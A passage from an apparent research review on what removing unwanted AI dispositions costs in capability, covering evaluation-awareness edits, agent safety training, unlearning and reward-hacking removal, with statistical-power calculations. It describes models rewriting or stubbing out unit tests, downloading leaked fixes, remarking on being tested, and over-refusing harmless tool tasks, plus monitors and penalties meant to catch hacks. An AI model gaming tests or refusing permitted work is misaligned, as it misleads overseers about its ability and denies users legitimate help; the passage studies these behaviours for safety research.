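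The edit clearly stopped QwQ from writing about tests, but it is much less clear how far it stopped QwQ from recognising them. Even if stopping the remarks causes little capability loss, an edit that also removed the recognition might cause more.

### Two runs of 100 questions

To measure the capability cost, Feng and colleagues used GPQA-Diamond (very hard multiple-choice science questions), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and IFEval. They ran the first 100 questions of each benchmark twice, with different random seeds, which determine the chance element in a model's answers. These are QwQ's average scores in percent, with the targeted edit first and the random edit second:

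| Neurons frozen | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 84.0 | 86.7 |
| 1,000 | 69.5, 65.7 | 86.5, 86.0 | 86.7, 86.1 |
| 5,000 | 66.8, 66.5 | 84.0, 86.5 | 88.1, 86.0 |
| 10,000 | 64.0, 64.8 | 88.5, 85.0 | 86.6, 87.2 |
| 20,000 | 65.7, 63.8 | 83.0, 86.0 | 87.0, 86.0 |
| 30,000 | 67.3, 65.5 | 83.9, 86.0 | 86.2, 84.7 |

The targeted edit never scored more than 3 points below the random one, and the scores fluctuated rather than declining steadily as the number of frozen neurons grew. On MATH-500, the targeted edit scored 88.5% with 10,000 frozen neurons and 83.0% with 20,000, a difference probably due more to chance than to skill. In OLMo after reinforcement learning, freezing 30,000 targeted neurons gave lower scores than the random edit on all three benchmarks, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 points.

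Feng and colleagues write in their main text that the edit doesn't change accuracy on general benchmarks. In their appendix, they report only that they found no large decline, and they warn that the comparisons are imprecise. They also excluded questions on which the model ran out of time. This hardly affected QwQ, but only 90 to 99 of OLMo's 100 GPQA answers counted in each run. If an edit makes a model reason in circles until time runs out, excluding those questions hides the damage. Counting them as wrong would be safer.

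### The smallest drop a benchmark can detect

How imprecise are such comparisons? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. A different sample would give a somewhat different score, and the standard error (SE) measures how much the score typically varies for this reason. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly,

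SE of a score = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If two models' scores come from separate runs and nobody matches up the individual questions, the comparison is unpaired, and

SE of the difference = √(SE of one score² + SE of the other score²)

HumanEval has 164 programming problems. If a model solves 45% of them, the standard error of its score is 3.9 points. If the edited model scores about the same, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is 5.5 points.

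By the usual convention, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone would produce one that large only 5% of the time. Here that threshold is 10.8 points. But a true drop of 10.8 points would pass it only about half the time, since chance is as likely to shrink the measured drop as to enlarge it. Researchers usually want at least an 80% probability of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. That requires a true drop another 0.84 standard errors larger:

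smallest detectable drop = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE of the difference = 2.8 × SE of the difference

For HumanEval, this comes to about 15 points. The edited model would have to fall from 45% to 30%, a third of its score, before the test could reliably detect the drop. If the true drop were 8 points, about two in three such experiments would find no significant difference.

At the same accuracy, the smallest detectable drop is even larger for a single run of 100 questions. At Feng and colleagues' scores, with one unpaired run per model, it is about 19 points on GPQA-Diamond, 15 on MATH-500 and 13 on IFEval. Their second run repeats the same questions, so it lowers these limits by less than 100 new questions would. Even if it lowered them by as much, they would still be about 13, 10 and 10 points.

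The error margins that Feng and colleagues report show only how far their two runs differed, not how much the score depends on which problems were chosen. They list the unedited QwQ's MATH-500 score as 84.0 ± 0.0 because both runs gave the same total, but a different set of 100 problems could easily have given a score 3 or 4 points higher or lower.

### Pairing by question

An edited model and its original usually answer the same questions, and Miller recommends using this. Some questions are hard for both models and some are easy for both. Comparing the two answers to each question cancels much of that shared variation. When answers are simply right or wrong, the calculation can use the flip rate:

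SE of a paired difference = √((flip rate − difference²) ÷ n)

If an edit flipped 12% of the answers on HumanEval, the smallest detectable drop would be about 8 points. If it flipped 30%, the smallest detectable drop would be about 12 points. If the two models' answers were unrelated, nearly half would differ, and the smallest detectable drop would be back to about 15 points. Pairing the answers requires no extra testing, but researchers have to keep the result for each question, and outsiders can check the calculation only if those results are public.

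Asking each question several times also lets a test detect smaller drops, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers. Miller gives an example with 198 questions, the same number as in GPQA-Diamond. With paired analysis, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable drop from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The example assumes that the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, and that the two models agree only moderately on which questions are hard.

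On the same assumptions, a test of 100 questions with two answers each can detect only losses of about 15 points or more. An edited model should agree with its original more closely than those assumptions imply, but even perfect agreement would only lower the limit to about 11 points. A real loss of 5 points on any one of Feng and colleagues' benchmarks would therefore probably have gone unnoticed.

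All these figures assume the questions are independent. Reading benchmarks often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error on DROP. Agentic benchmarks may have the same problem when many tasks share one simulated office or code base.

### Stating an upper bound on the loss

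Tang and Khanna give readers more to work with than most, because they print each change in score divided by its standard error. They applied the same unlearning method to two models, adding their extra step for separating representations to only one. In the table, the first three columns of figures describe the benchmarks and their results, and the last two follow from those results:

| Benchmark | Questions | Change in points | Change ÷ SE | Smallest detectable drop | Upper bound on loss |
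|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | +0.3 | 0.59 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | +1.0 | 0.53 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| IFEval (strict, by prompt) | 541 | +0.4 | 0.12 | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| MBPP | 500 | −0.6 | 0.19 | 8.8 | 5.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | −3.7 | 0.67 | 15.3 | 12.7 |

The upper bound is

upper bound on loss = measured loss + 1.645 × SE of the difference

where a gain counts as a negative loss. If the true loss were larger than this bound, an experiment would measure a loss as small as the observed one less than 5% of the time.

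None of the changes is close to significant. Tang and Khanna apply the same standard to gains and losses, and conclude that capability was "preserved" rather than improved. They are right not to claim the gains, but "preserved" is much better supported in some rows than in others. On MMLU, the data rule out a loss of more than 0.6 points. On HumanEval, they are compatible with no loss and with a loss of 12 points, over a quarter of the original score. Their ratios match the unpaired formula, so pairing the answers would probably have narrowed the bounds. The bounds cover only the extra step, because the reference model had already gone through unlearning.

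A similar bound on the loss in Feng and colleagues' results is more informative than their claim of unchanged accuracy. QwQ averaged 79.1% over the three benchmarks with 30,000 neurons frozen, 78.9% without an edit, and 78.7% after the random edit. Even if we assume the second run adds no information, the data rule out an average loss of more than about 5 points relative to either the unedited or the randomly edited model. For OLMo, the bound is about 6 points. Both bounds apply to averages, so a larger loss on one benchmark could be offset by a gain on another, and the averages could also miss some loss on the excluded questions.

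It is better to decide before the experiment how large a loss would matter, and then use enough questions to detect it. For a paired comparison, the number required is roughly

n = 7.84 × flip rate ÷ (smallest loss that matters)²

where 7.84 is 2.8 squared. With a flip rate of 12%, detecting a loss of 2 points takes about 2,350 questions, and detecting a loss of 1 point takes about 9,400. Miller works through a case with a 3-point difference that needs 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

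Tests of agents rarely come close to this. Huang and colleagues tested their backdoored agents on 40 office tasks. If an edit flipped the outcome of 30% of those tasks, even a paired comparison with one attempt per task could reliably detect only a drop of more than 20 percentage points. However, a much smaller loss at each step could add up over a long task.

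## Tool-using models tested again after safety training and unlearning

When researchers gave tools to models that had been through safety training or unlearning, some performance losses were far too large to be due to chance, but their cause was unclear. A model can fail a task with tools by refusing it, never calling the tool, calling it incorrectly, or returning no final answer.

### Safety training with little apparent loss

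A model that refuses to explain a crime may still help commit one when it has tools. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused nearly 90% or more of the harmful questions in a text-only benchmark, but under 20% of harmful tasks with tools. Zhang, Yin and colleagues wanted to remove this disposition to carry out harmful requests.

Their method fine-tunes a model on 18,749 examples. Some are harmful requests paired with refusals written by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Others are harmless tasks, each with a full record of Mistral-Large completing it with simulated tools. A further 4,010 examples come from two public collections of tool use. The harmless examples are included to limit the loss of capability.

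Zhang and colleagues measured both removal and cost on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. Each task has a list of conditions written by people, such as whether the model called a certain function with the right parameters. A language model judges whatever needs interpretation, such as whether a piece of generated text is plausible. A task can earn partial credit. These are the results in percent, before and after training:

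| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks | Harmless tasks with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0 → 79.5 | 0.0 → 2.8 | 69.1 → 63.3 | 35.8 → 35.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21.6 → 85.8 | 0.0 → 5.7 | 53.4 → 64.2 | 16.5 → 36.4 |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8 → 88.6 | 0.6 → 12.5 | 45.9 → 53.5 | 21.0 → 27.3 |

Two of the three models improved on harmless tasks even though they refused more of them, so their alignment tax was apparently negative. They probably improved because the training data included thousands of demonstrations of tool use, many with simulated tools like those in the test. When Zhang and colleagues left their own harmless examples out of the training data, Qwen's score fell to about 35%, well below where it had started.

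The gains also depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried a format called ReAct, which tells a model to reason before each action. With it, the original Qwen scored 69.3% and the trained one 66.3%. The other two models' scores also fell slightly after training, from 68.7% to 66.8% and from 52.0% to 51.5%. Some of the apparent gain from training was therefore ability that a better prompt could already bring out. The losses of 0.5 to 3 points are probably within the range of chance variation on 176 tasks. For the share of tasks with full marks, an unpaired comparison of this size can reliably detect only a drop of about 14 points.

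### The same data on another model

In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) got a very different result with the same data. They mainly found that agents are more likely to carry out a harmful request at the start of a conversation than after a few ordinary tasks, but they also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the AgentAlign data for one epoch, updating all of its weights.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Before | After |
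|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Safe behaviour on harmful tasks | 60.8% | 100.0% |
| SODA (their own) | Safe behaviour on harmful tasks | 44.1% | 91.4% |
| Agent Safety Bench | Safe behaviour, including borderline cases | 49.1% | 64.5% |
| BFCL Multi-Turn | Tasks that take several actions | 64.0% | 17.0% |
| API-Bank | Correct tool calls | 85.6% | 64.8% |

BFCL Multi-Turn has 200 tasks in a simulated environment that changes as the model acts. The grader compares the final state with the correct one, so one missed action can fail the whole task. API-Bank has 207 tasks covering 48 tools for uses such as scheduling and banking, and the grader compares the model's calls and their parameters with reference calls. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 284, not 207, so the score probably counts individual calls. If so, a model that makes one of two required calls gets half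 credit on API-Bank but probably none on BFCL.

On BFCL, the number of completed tasks fell from 128 to 34. The unmodified model scored between 64.0% and 67.0% in four runs, so ordinary variation between runs can't account for the drop.

### Why the two results disagree

Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the benchmarks. They describe theirs as harder and more realistic than the harmless half of AgentHarm, because a model has to get a whole sequence of calls right. That is plausible, but neither group tested its models on the other's measure of ability:

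| Models | Harmless AgentHarm tasks | BFCL and API-Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' three models | Small loss or a gain | Not tested |
| Sun and colleagues' Qwen3-4B | Not tested | Large loss |

Either missing result would help explain the difference. If the retrained Qwen3-4B did well on the harmless AgentHarm tasks, then that benchmark would not be detecting a severe loss. If it did badly, the benchmark would be able to detect the loss, and the difference would come from the models or the training.

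Zhang and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights that limit how far a model can change, while Sun and colleagues changed every weight. The starting models also differed. Qwen3-4B already completed 64% of the BFCL tasks, and imitating records from an older model may help a weak tool user but harm a strong one. Stricter scoring alone doesn't seem to explain the different results, because none of Zhang and colleagues' models lost ground in tasks completed with full marks.

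The retrained Qwen3-4B also seems to have lost more of the disposition than Zhang and colleagues' models did. It behaved safely on every harmful AgentHarm task, whereas their models refused 80% to 89% of them, though refusing and behaving safely aren't quite the same measure. Zhang and colleagues warned that too much training on this data makes a model refuse harmless requests, and recommended about one epoch. One epoch may already be too much for a different model whose weights are all free to change.

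This result comes from one small model and one training recipe. It shows that the data can make a model much safer and much worse with tools at the same time, but not how often that happens or whether learning to refuse was the cause. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the AgentAlign data without the harmful requests would be a useful control. If its BFCL score fell just as far, the damage would come from the retraining rather than from removing the disposition. There is precedent for this, since Huang and colleagues' agent completed none of its everyday tasks after harmless fine-tuning because it left out one formatting marker.

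### Losing a skill or losing a habit

Sun and colleagues write that the retrained model became overly cautious and largely stopped making tool calls, but they don't report how often it made them. Their description is hard to accept in general because the model scored 64.8% on API-Bank, which required making many correct calls. It may have stopped calling tools mainly on BFCL, perhaps by ending tasks early after a first call. A modest loss at each call would also have a larger effect on a task that needs several calls.

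In another experiment, Sun and colleagues left the weights of Qwen3-4B unchanged and filled the conversation with 20 ordinary tasks, each followed by a short reply such as "Sure, I can help" and no tool call. The model's API-Bank score then fell from 84.9% to 66.9%, nearly as much as after the retraining. The ability was still in the weights, but the model had picked up from the conversation that it could answer such requests in plain text. On BFCL, the same manipulation lowered the score by 13 points, compared with 47 for the retraining, so a changed habit of this kind may explain most of the API-Bank loss but much less of the BFCL loss.

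One could test whether the retrained model had lost a skill or a habit by showing it a history of correct tool calls made by the original model, or by requiring it to begin with a call. Sun and colleagues tested it after 5, 10 and 20 warm-up tasks, and its BFCL score stayed between 14.0% and 18.5%. But the retrained model produced that history itself, so if it skipped calls during the warm-up, the history would have reinforced the habit of skipping them.

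An agent that won't use its tools is equally useless to a customer whether training destroyed the ability or only suppressed it. The distinction matters for entanglement because, if a better prompt restores the score, the training didn't destroy a mechanism that refusal and tool use share.

### Unlearned models with a search tool

In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed facts rather than a disposition, but they recorded some of the behaviour that the AgentAlign re-test left out. Their benchmark, AUBench, uses TOFU's 200 invented authors. They started with versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B that had learned facts about all 200 authors, and made them unlearn the facts about ten. The models were supposed to answer the 3,800 questions about the other 190 as before.

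They compared three unlearning methods:

- Gradient difference makes the unwanted answers less probable while training the model to keep giving the correct answers about the other authors.
- KL minimization also makes the unwanted answers less probable, but protects the rest by keeping the model's next-token probabilities on the other authors close to those of the original.
- Negative preference optimization treats the unwanted answers as rejected responses and pushes their probability down relative to the original model, with less force as they become rarer.

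Lin and colleagues used the last method without any training on the material to keep, and for ten epochs instead of five.

They then gave each unlearned model a search tool over a fixed set of local pages about the authors, so that changes to the live web couldn't affect the results. The score is F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. These are the results in percent for the questions about authors the models should have remembered:

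| Model and method | Score without tools | Score with search | Questions on which it searched | Empty answers with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 50.2 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama, gradient difference | 48.7 | 24.8 | 97.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama, KL minimization | 50.4 | 24.8 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama, negative preference optimization | 34.4 | 15.2 | 48.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, original | 43.4 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
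| Qwen, gradient difference | 32.0 | 5.3 | 80.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen, KL minimization | 19.1 | 18.7 | 57.8 | 23.6 |
| Qwen, negative preference optimization | 24.7 | 15.1 | 76.4 | 25.2 |

All six models scored lower with a search tool than without one, although the drop for Qwen after KL minimization was tiny. The table also shows two different kinds of failure.

On Llama, negative preference optimization halved the rate at which the model searched, and the model's answers probably got worse even when it didn't search. The lower search rate alone doesn't explain its low score, because it could still answer from its weights, and it scored 34.4 without tools. If its searches had gone as well as those of the other two Llama models, its answers without a search would have averaged only about 6.

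On Qwen, many answers were blank. A blank answer scores zero, so dividing each score by the share of answers that weren't blank gives the average for the rest, which is about 11 for gradient difference, 24 for KL minimization and 20 for negative preference optimization. For KL minimization, this average is higher than the score without tools, so blank answers account for all of its small drop, unless they were mostly on the harder questions. For gradient difference, the average is still much lower than the 32.0 it scored without tools.

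Lin and colleagues don't establish why the answers were blank. Qwen may have reached its fixed output limit before it gave an answer. In every condition they report, the share of blank answers was no higher than the share of questions on which the model searched, which is consistent with it searching and then failing to finish. If so, a higher limit might recover much of the loss.

### The original model never had the tool

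Lin and colleagues tested the original models only without tools, so we can't tell whether unlearning damaged the models' ability to use them. After KL minimization, Llama scored 24.8 with search. If the original would have scored about 25 with search, unlearning didn't lower the score, but if it would have scored 70, unlearning lowered it by about 45 points. A score of 70 is plausible, since the same unlearned model reached 71.2 when a memory system put stored records into its prompt.

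The same KL-minimization model is the best substitute for the missing baseline, because without tools its score on the authors to be kept differed from the original's by only 0.3 points (95% interval 0.0 to 0.6). Its score halved when it had the search tool, which suggests that much of the drop comes from the tool setup and would have affected the original too. But unlearning could have damaged tool use while leaving answers without tools intact, which is the kind of hidden loss at issue here.

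After KL minimization, Llama scored 71.2 with the stored records alone and 28.5 when it also had the search tool. Adding the tool lowered the score by about 43 points even though the useful records were already in the prompt, so a failure to find the facts can't be the main reason for the drop. Either the search results misled the model, or the tool format changed how it answered.

Lin and colleagues suggest that unlearning left Llama with knowledge that conflicts with what it finds by searching. This explanation is plausible for the ten forgotten authors. It is less convincing for the others after KL minimization, because the model's answers about them had hardly changed, leaving little new knowledge to conflict with the search results.

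The unlearned Llama models can be compared with each other without the missing baseline, because they had the same starting point and the same tool. The difference between a search rate of 48.5% after negative preference optimization and more than 97% after the other two methods is therefore real. But negative preference optimization also removed far more knowledge, cutting the score on the forgotten authors from 49.8 to 27.0, while the other two methods left it at 43.5 and 47.9. Without a comparison at matched levels of removal, it's unclear whether the lower search rate comes from the method itself or from more thorough unlearning.

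### A benchmark with a baseline

In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models as ReAct agents with three lookup tools, both before and after unlearning. They trained the models on the personal details of 5,000 invented people, then made them unlearn 1,000 of those people. A run counts as failed if the agent doesn't finish with a proper final answer, for example because the software can't parse its output or it reaches the six-step limit.

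The table gives the share of failed runs on questions about the people the model was meant to forget, followed by TOFU's "model utility", a standard score for retained ability that runs from 0 to 1. "I don't know" training rewards the model for giving that answer when asked about those people.

| State of the model | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 46%, 0.90 | 0%, 0.91 | 37%, 0.90 |
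| Gradient difference | 94%, 0.13 | 73%, 0.50 | 100%, 0.01 |
| Negative preference optimization | 31%, 0.90 | 55%, 0.85 | 10%, 0.89 |
| "I don't know" training | 98%, 0.90 | 45%, 0.75 | 9%, 0.91 |
| Never trained on those people | 63%, 0.90 | 0%, 0.92 | 6%, 0.90 |

Llama failed 31% of its runs after negative preference optimization, but it had failed 46% before unlearning, so the 31% alone would misleadingly suggest serious damage. The measured damage also depends on which model is used for comparison. After "I don't know" training, Llama's failure rate was 52 percentage points higher than before, but only 35 points higher than that of a model that had never learned about those people.

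That Llama model is among the clearest cases of a standard measure missing a loss in agentic work. Its utility score stayed at 0.90 while nearly all of its runs failed. Those runs were on questions the model is supposed to decline, and a plain "I don't know" in the wrong format also counts as a failed run, but the damage went well beyond those questions. Yu and colleagues also publish a combined score, which multiplies factors for forgetting, retention and the agent's stability. Dividing out forgetting and stability leaves a retention factor of about 0.41, which means that the facts the agent revealed about people it was meant to remember fell by about 59 percentage points.

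The pattern doesn't carry over to other models. Qwen3.5-9B failed less often after the same training. The methods also rank differently than in AUBench. In AUBench, gradient difference left Llama searching almost every time and negative preference optimization did the most harm, whereas in *K-Bench* gradient difference badly damaged Llama and negative preference optimization made its runs more reliable. The two studies used different data and training settings, so neither ranking is strong evidence about the methods in general.

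Yu and colleagues also ran something close to a random-edit control. They gave Llama an adapter trained on question-and-answer pairs about other people, then asked it about people whose details were in its prompt, in a set of passages or in a database. The adapter contained nothing about these people and removed nothing, but ordinary question-and-answer training was enough to override the agent format, and 92.8% of runs ended because the software couldn't parse the output. With the database, the model without an adapter failed only 9% of the time.

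This also matters for AUBench, because its models had learned about the invented authors from question-and-answer pairs before unlearning began. That earlier training may have caused some of their trouble with tools. Separating its effects from those of unlearning would require two baselines tested with the search tool, the model as its developer released it and the same model after it had learned about the authors.

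### Finding the step that failed

A final score combines several steps, and a tool-using model can fail at any of them. If a task requires one tool call, then

share solved = C × V × R × A × K

where C is the share of tasks on which the model calls the tool, V the share of those calls with valid arguments, R the share of valid calls that return the needed information, A the share of those cases in which the model gives any answer, and K the share of those answers that are correct. Measuring each factor for both the original and the edited model would show where the loss arose.

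For the AgentAlign re-test, C alone would have tested the claim that the model stopped calling tools. It would also have helped to record where the model stopped on multi-step tasks, and whether it refused or answered in plain text.

A model can have a perfect call rate (C) even when none of its calls work, which is why V is needed. When Yu and colleagues edited Llama's activations to suppress personal details, the agent planned the right lookup but filled in the placeholder "<full name>" instead of the person's name. The lookup returned nothing, and the agent repeated itself until it ran out of steps. This happened in 97% of the runs that broke down.

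Lin and colleagues report C and the share of blank answers, but not V or R, and they acknowledge that their scores can't distinguish failures in calling the tool, retrieval and answering. In one example, they asked Qwen about the early life of an author named Raven Marais, and with the search tool it described the childhood of a different author, Simon Makoni. It may have searched for the wrong name, received the wrong page, or received the right page and ignored it. The search query and the returned page would have shown which of these happened.

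A low call rate isn't always a fault, either. When Qwen had both stored records and the search tool, the version trained with KL minimization searched on only 0.1% of questions about the authors to be kept, yet scored highest of the three, at 63.0. It had little reason to search because the records were already in its prompt. C is therefore informative only on tasks that the model can't solve without the tool, and even then only when compared with the original model's call rate.

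## Training reward hacking out: lost ability or lost false credit

A model that reward hacks gets credit for some tasks it never solved, so removing the habit lowers its score even if it can still do everything it could before. This problem doesn't arise when an unlearned model completes fewer tasks with tools, because the original model really did complete the tasks it got credit for.

### How tests teach cheating

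When the grader is a set of tests, the learning algorithm receives no information about a program except its reward. If the model rewrites the tests so that anything passes, the next update makes such rewrites more likely, just as it would make a correct solution more likely.

A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts:

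advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. On a hard problem, 15 of 16 attempts compile but fail the tests, and in the other the model replaces the tests with its own. The hack has an advantage of 3.75, and each honest failure has an advantage of −0.25. An honest solution would have earned as much as the hack, but on hard problems there may be none among the attempts.

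An agent can hack the reward even when it can't edit the tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes coding agents that were supposed to repair a bug but instead downloaded the published fix or recovered a leaked solution from files left in the environment. This could raise their scores without making them any better at repairing bugs.

### Subtracting the hacks

The score that a developer sees has two parts:

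observed score = honest solutions + undetected hacks

Suppose a model passes 60% of its tasks, and 15 of those 60 points come from hacks. After training removes all hacking, it passes 50%.

| | Observed score | Hacked | Verified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| After removal | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Change | −10 | −15 | +5 |

The verified score counts only tasks that the model solved, according to a grader it can't influence. By that measure, the model gained 5 points. Its apparent score fell by 10 because it also lost 15 points of false credit.

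The correction depends on detecting hacks accurately. If the developer finds just 10 of the 15 hacked points, the original model's verified score appears to be 50 and the gain disappears. Counting legitimate answers as hacks makes the verified score too low. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where its answer could overwrite the function that ran the tests. The trained model hacked 79% of the time on evaluation problems. In another 14% of cases, it overwrote the function but also gave a correct answer. Treating every overwrite as a hack would have removed 14 points of real ability from its score.

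A program that passes the tests honestly can still be wrong, because a small set of tests can miss an ordinary bug. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for this with hidden tests in *HACKTRACE*. They trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems, with and without a penalty from a monitor that reads the model's activations for signs of a shortcut. In one comparison, 85.1% of passes without the penalty were cheating, and 8.3% of all attempts passed honestly. With a strong penalty, the figures were 1.5% and 30.8%. These shares imply that the observed pass rate fell from about 56% to about 31%, while the honest pass rate rose by more than 22 points. Across their settings, the share of attempts that passed honestly and also passed the hidden tests was 3% to 6% without a penalty and 16% to 17% with one, so the gain is real but smaller than the count of honest passes suggests.

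Even a perfectly verified score can understate ability, because a model that hacks a task might have been able to solve it. In the worked example, the original model's true ability lies somewhere between 45%, if it could have solved none of the hacked tasks, and 60%, if it could have solved them all. The edited model's 50% could therefore be anything from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 10. One way to narrow this range is to test both models where hacking is impossible.

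### Three phases of hacking

Wu and Tang built their evaluation this way in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026). They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming. As in the example above, the reward was 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing. The models had write access to the test function, though no prompt told them to use it.

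Hacking developed in three phases, which recurred in all five training runs of each model:

- In the first 10 or so steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little. Their new tests still checked the answer, and their own solutions failed them.
- Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
- After that, they returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. This soon dominated the training.

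Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to hacking because honest attempts so rarely earned reward, and they tested this in two ways. On easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still went back to hacking. They also limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

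This suggests that false credit is concentrated on the hardest tasks. Those are the tasks where a drop in the observed score after removal is most likely to reflect lost false credit rather than lost skill, and where a real loss of skill would be most serious.

### A penalty from inside the model

To discourage hacking, Wu and Tang looked for a "shortcut" direction in the models' activations. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In one pair, the speaker either closes support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric rewards closures, or fixes the underlying problem. They took the average difference in activations over 60 of the pairs as the direction, which correctly ordered the sentences in all 20 remaining pairs.

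During training, each attempt received a score for how far its activations lay along this direction. Wu and Tang expressed the score as *z*, the number of standard deviations above the average for the group. In the more successful of two versions, an attempt with a positive *z* had its reward changed to

new reward = reward × (1 − α × σ(z))

where σ is a function that rises from 0.5 at *z* = 0 towards 1, and α sets the strength. They chose α = 2, which makes the bracket negative for every positive *z*. An attempt with an above-average shortcut score therefore lost its whole reward and more, even if it was honest. About half of the attempts in a typical group are above average, so one would expect this penalty to interfere with learning to program.

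Wu and Tang gave the models write access to the tests when measuring the hack rate, since otherwise there would be nothing to exploit. They removed that access when measuring ability, so no hack could raise the score. The table gives all results in percent. The first row for each model is a version trained without write access, which had no chance to learn the hack.

| Model | Training | Hack rate | LeetCode | HumanEval | MBPP |
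|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | No write access | 2.5 | 15.2 | 68.2 | 52.4 |
| Phi | Write access | 99.9 | 1.2 | 57.3 | 48.2 |
| Phi | Write access, penalty from an outside judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 61.2 | 49.2 |
| Phi | Write access, shortcut penalty | 24.9 | 12.0 | 65.2 | 51.0 |
| Llama | No write access | 1.9 | 6.8 | 48.7 | 42.2 |
| Llama | Write access | 78.9 | 1.9 | 43.2 | 40.2 |
| Llama | Write access, penalty from an outside judge | 23.6 | 4.3 | 45.1 | 40.8 |
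| Llama | Write access, shortcut penalty | 15.1 | 5.1 | 47.6 | 41.8 |

The penalised Phi scored 10.8 points higher on LeetCode, 7.9 on HumanEval and 2.8 on MBPP than the version that learned to hack freely, but 3.2, 3.0 and 1.4 points lower than the version that had no chance to hack. The HumanEval differences are well below the roughly 15 points needed for reliable detection on that benchmark. But the gains over the hacking version appeared on every benchmark for both models, and again in two Qwen3 models, where LeetCode scores rose from 11.5% to 20.1% and from 14.0% to 24.5%.

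The penalty itself probably did not cause the remaining deficit. Wu and Tang also applied it to training without write access, where there was almost no hacking to prevent. Phi's LeetCode score was 15.0% with the penalty and 15.2% without it, and Llama's was 6.8% either way. The penalty evidently did little harm, even though it took reward from honest attempts. The deficit more likely remained because the penalty failed to stop all the hacking. The penalised Phi still hacked a quarter of the time, and the updates that rewarded those hacks did not improve its programming.

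The hacking Phi's 1.2% on LeetCode is a poor measure of its ability, since the same model solved 57.3% of HumanEval's problems and so could still write working programs. On LeetCode, it had learned to submit a fake test with any solution, and removing write access doesn't make a model start trying to solve the problems again. Closing the loophole excludes false credit, but a low score may still reflect habit as much as lack of skill. Wu and Tang give no scores from before training, which would have helped to separate skill the models failed to gain from skill they stopped using.

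### When the penalty falls on honest work

Wong and colleagues used nearly the same loophole and also compared each model with one trained without the loophole. When the monitor identified hacks perfectly, penalising them reduced hacking to about 0%, and the model solved more problems than the one that never had the loophole. They did not expect this result and have no explanation for it, but they suggest that the model trained without the loophole may also have been wasting effort on something like hacking that went unnoticed.

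Less accurate monitors caused a real loss of coding ability. Wong and colleagues flipped some of the perfect monitor's labels to lower its accuracy to 90% or 70%, and also tried a language model as a judge, which was right only about half the time during training. Across their runs, monitor accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the trained model's coding performance when they penalised flagged answers, and 0.83 when they discarded them. At the same accuracy, discarding reduced performance by about 2.3 points less than penalising, but hacking emerged more often.

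They attribute this to GRPO giving one reward to a whole answer. If a monitor wrongly flags a correct program, the penalty discourages everything in it, including good programming. The model does lose ability this way, but this can happen even if hacking and programming share no mechanisms inside it. A study that finds lower verified scores after penalising hacks should report how many honest answers the monitor flagged before concluding that entanglement caused the drop.

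### Filtering, penalties and inoculation

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, made the verified score exact by choosing a task that is easy to check. The model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. It receives a solution file and a test file and returns both, so it can change either. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the original target using the original numbers. A hack is any attempt that earns the proxy reward but not the true one. Training never uses the true reward directly.

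Most of the models tested didn't learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone. They often learned to if they were first fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which passed the test, though about 1.2% of them cheated. Qwen2.5-7B hardly hacked after the fine-tuning, but hacked in 96% of cases after reinforcement learning. Its true reward fell as the hacking spread, so hacks were also replacing honest solutions that it could have found.

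Khalifa and colleagues then tried four ways to prevent this in the same model:

- Filtering removed the cheating solutions before the fine-tuning.
- Penalties reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.
- Defensive prompts told the model not to change the test, in a milder and a stricter version.
- Inoculation prompting did the reverse. During training, an added instruction described the loophole and how to use it, and the researchers removed the instruction for testing. The idea is that a model which cheats because it was told to will learn to cheat only when told to.

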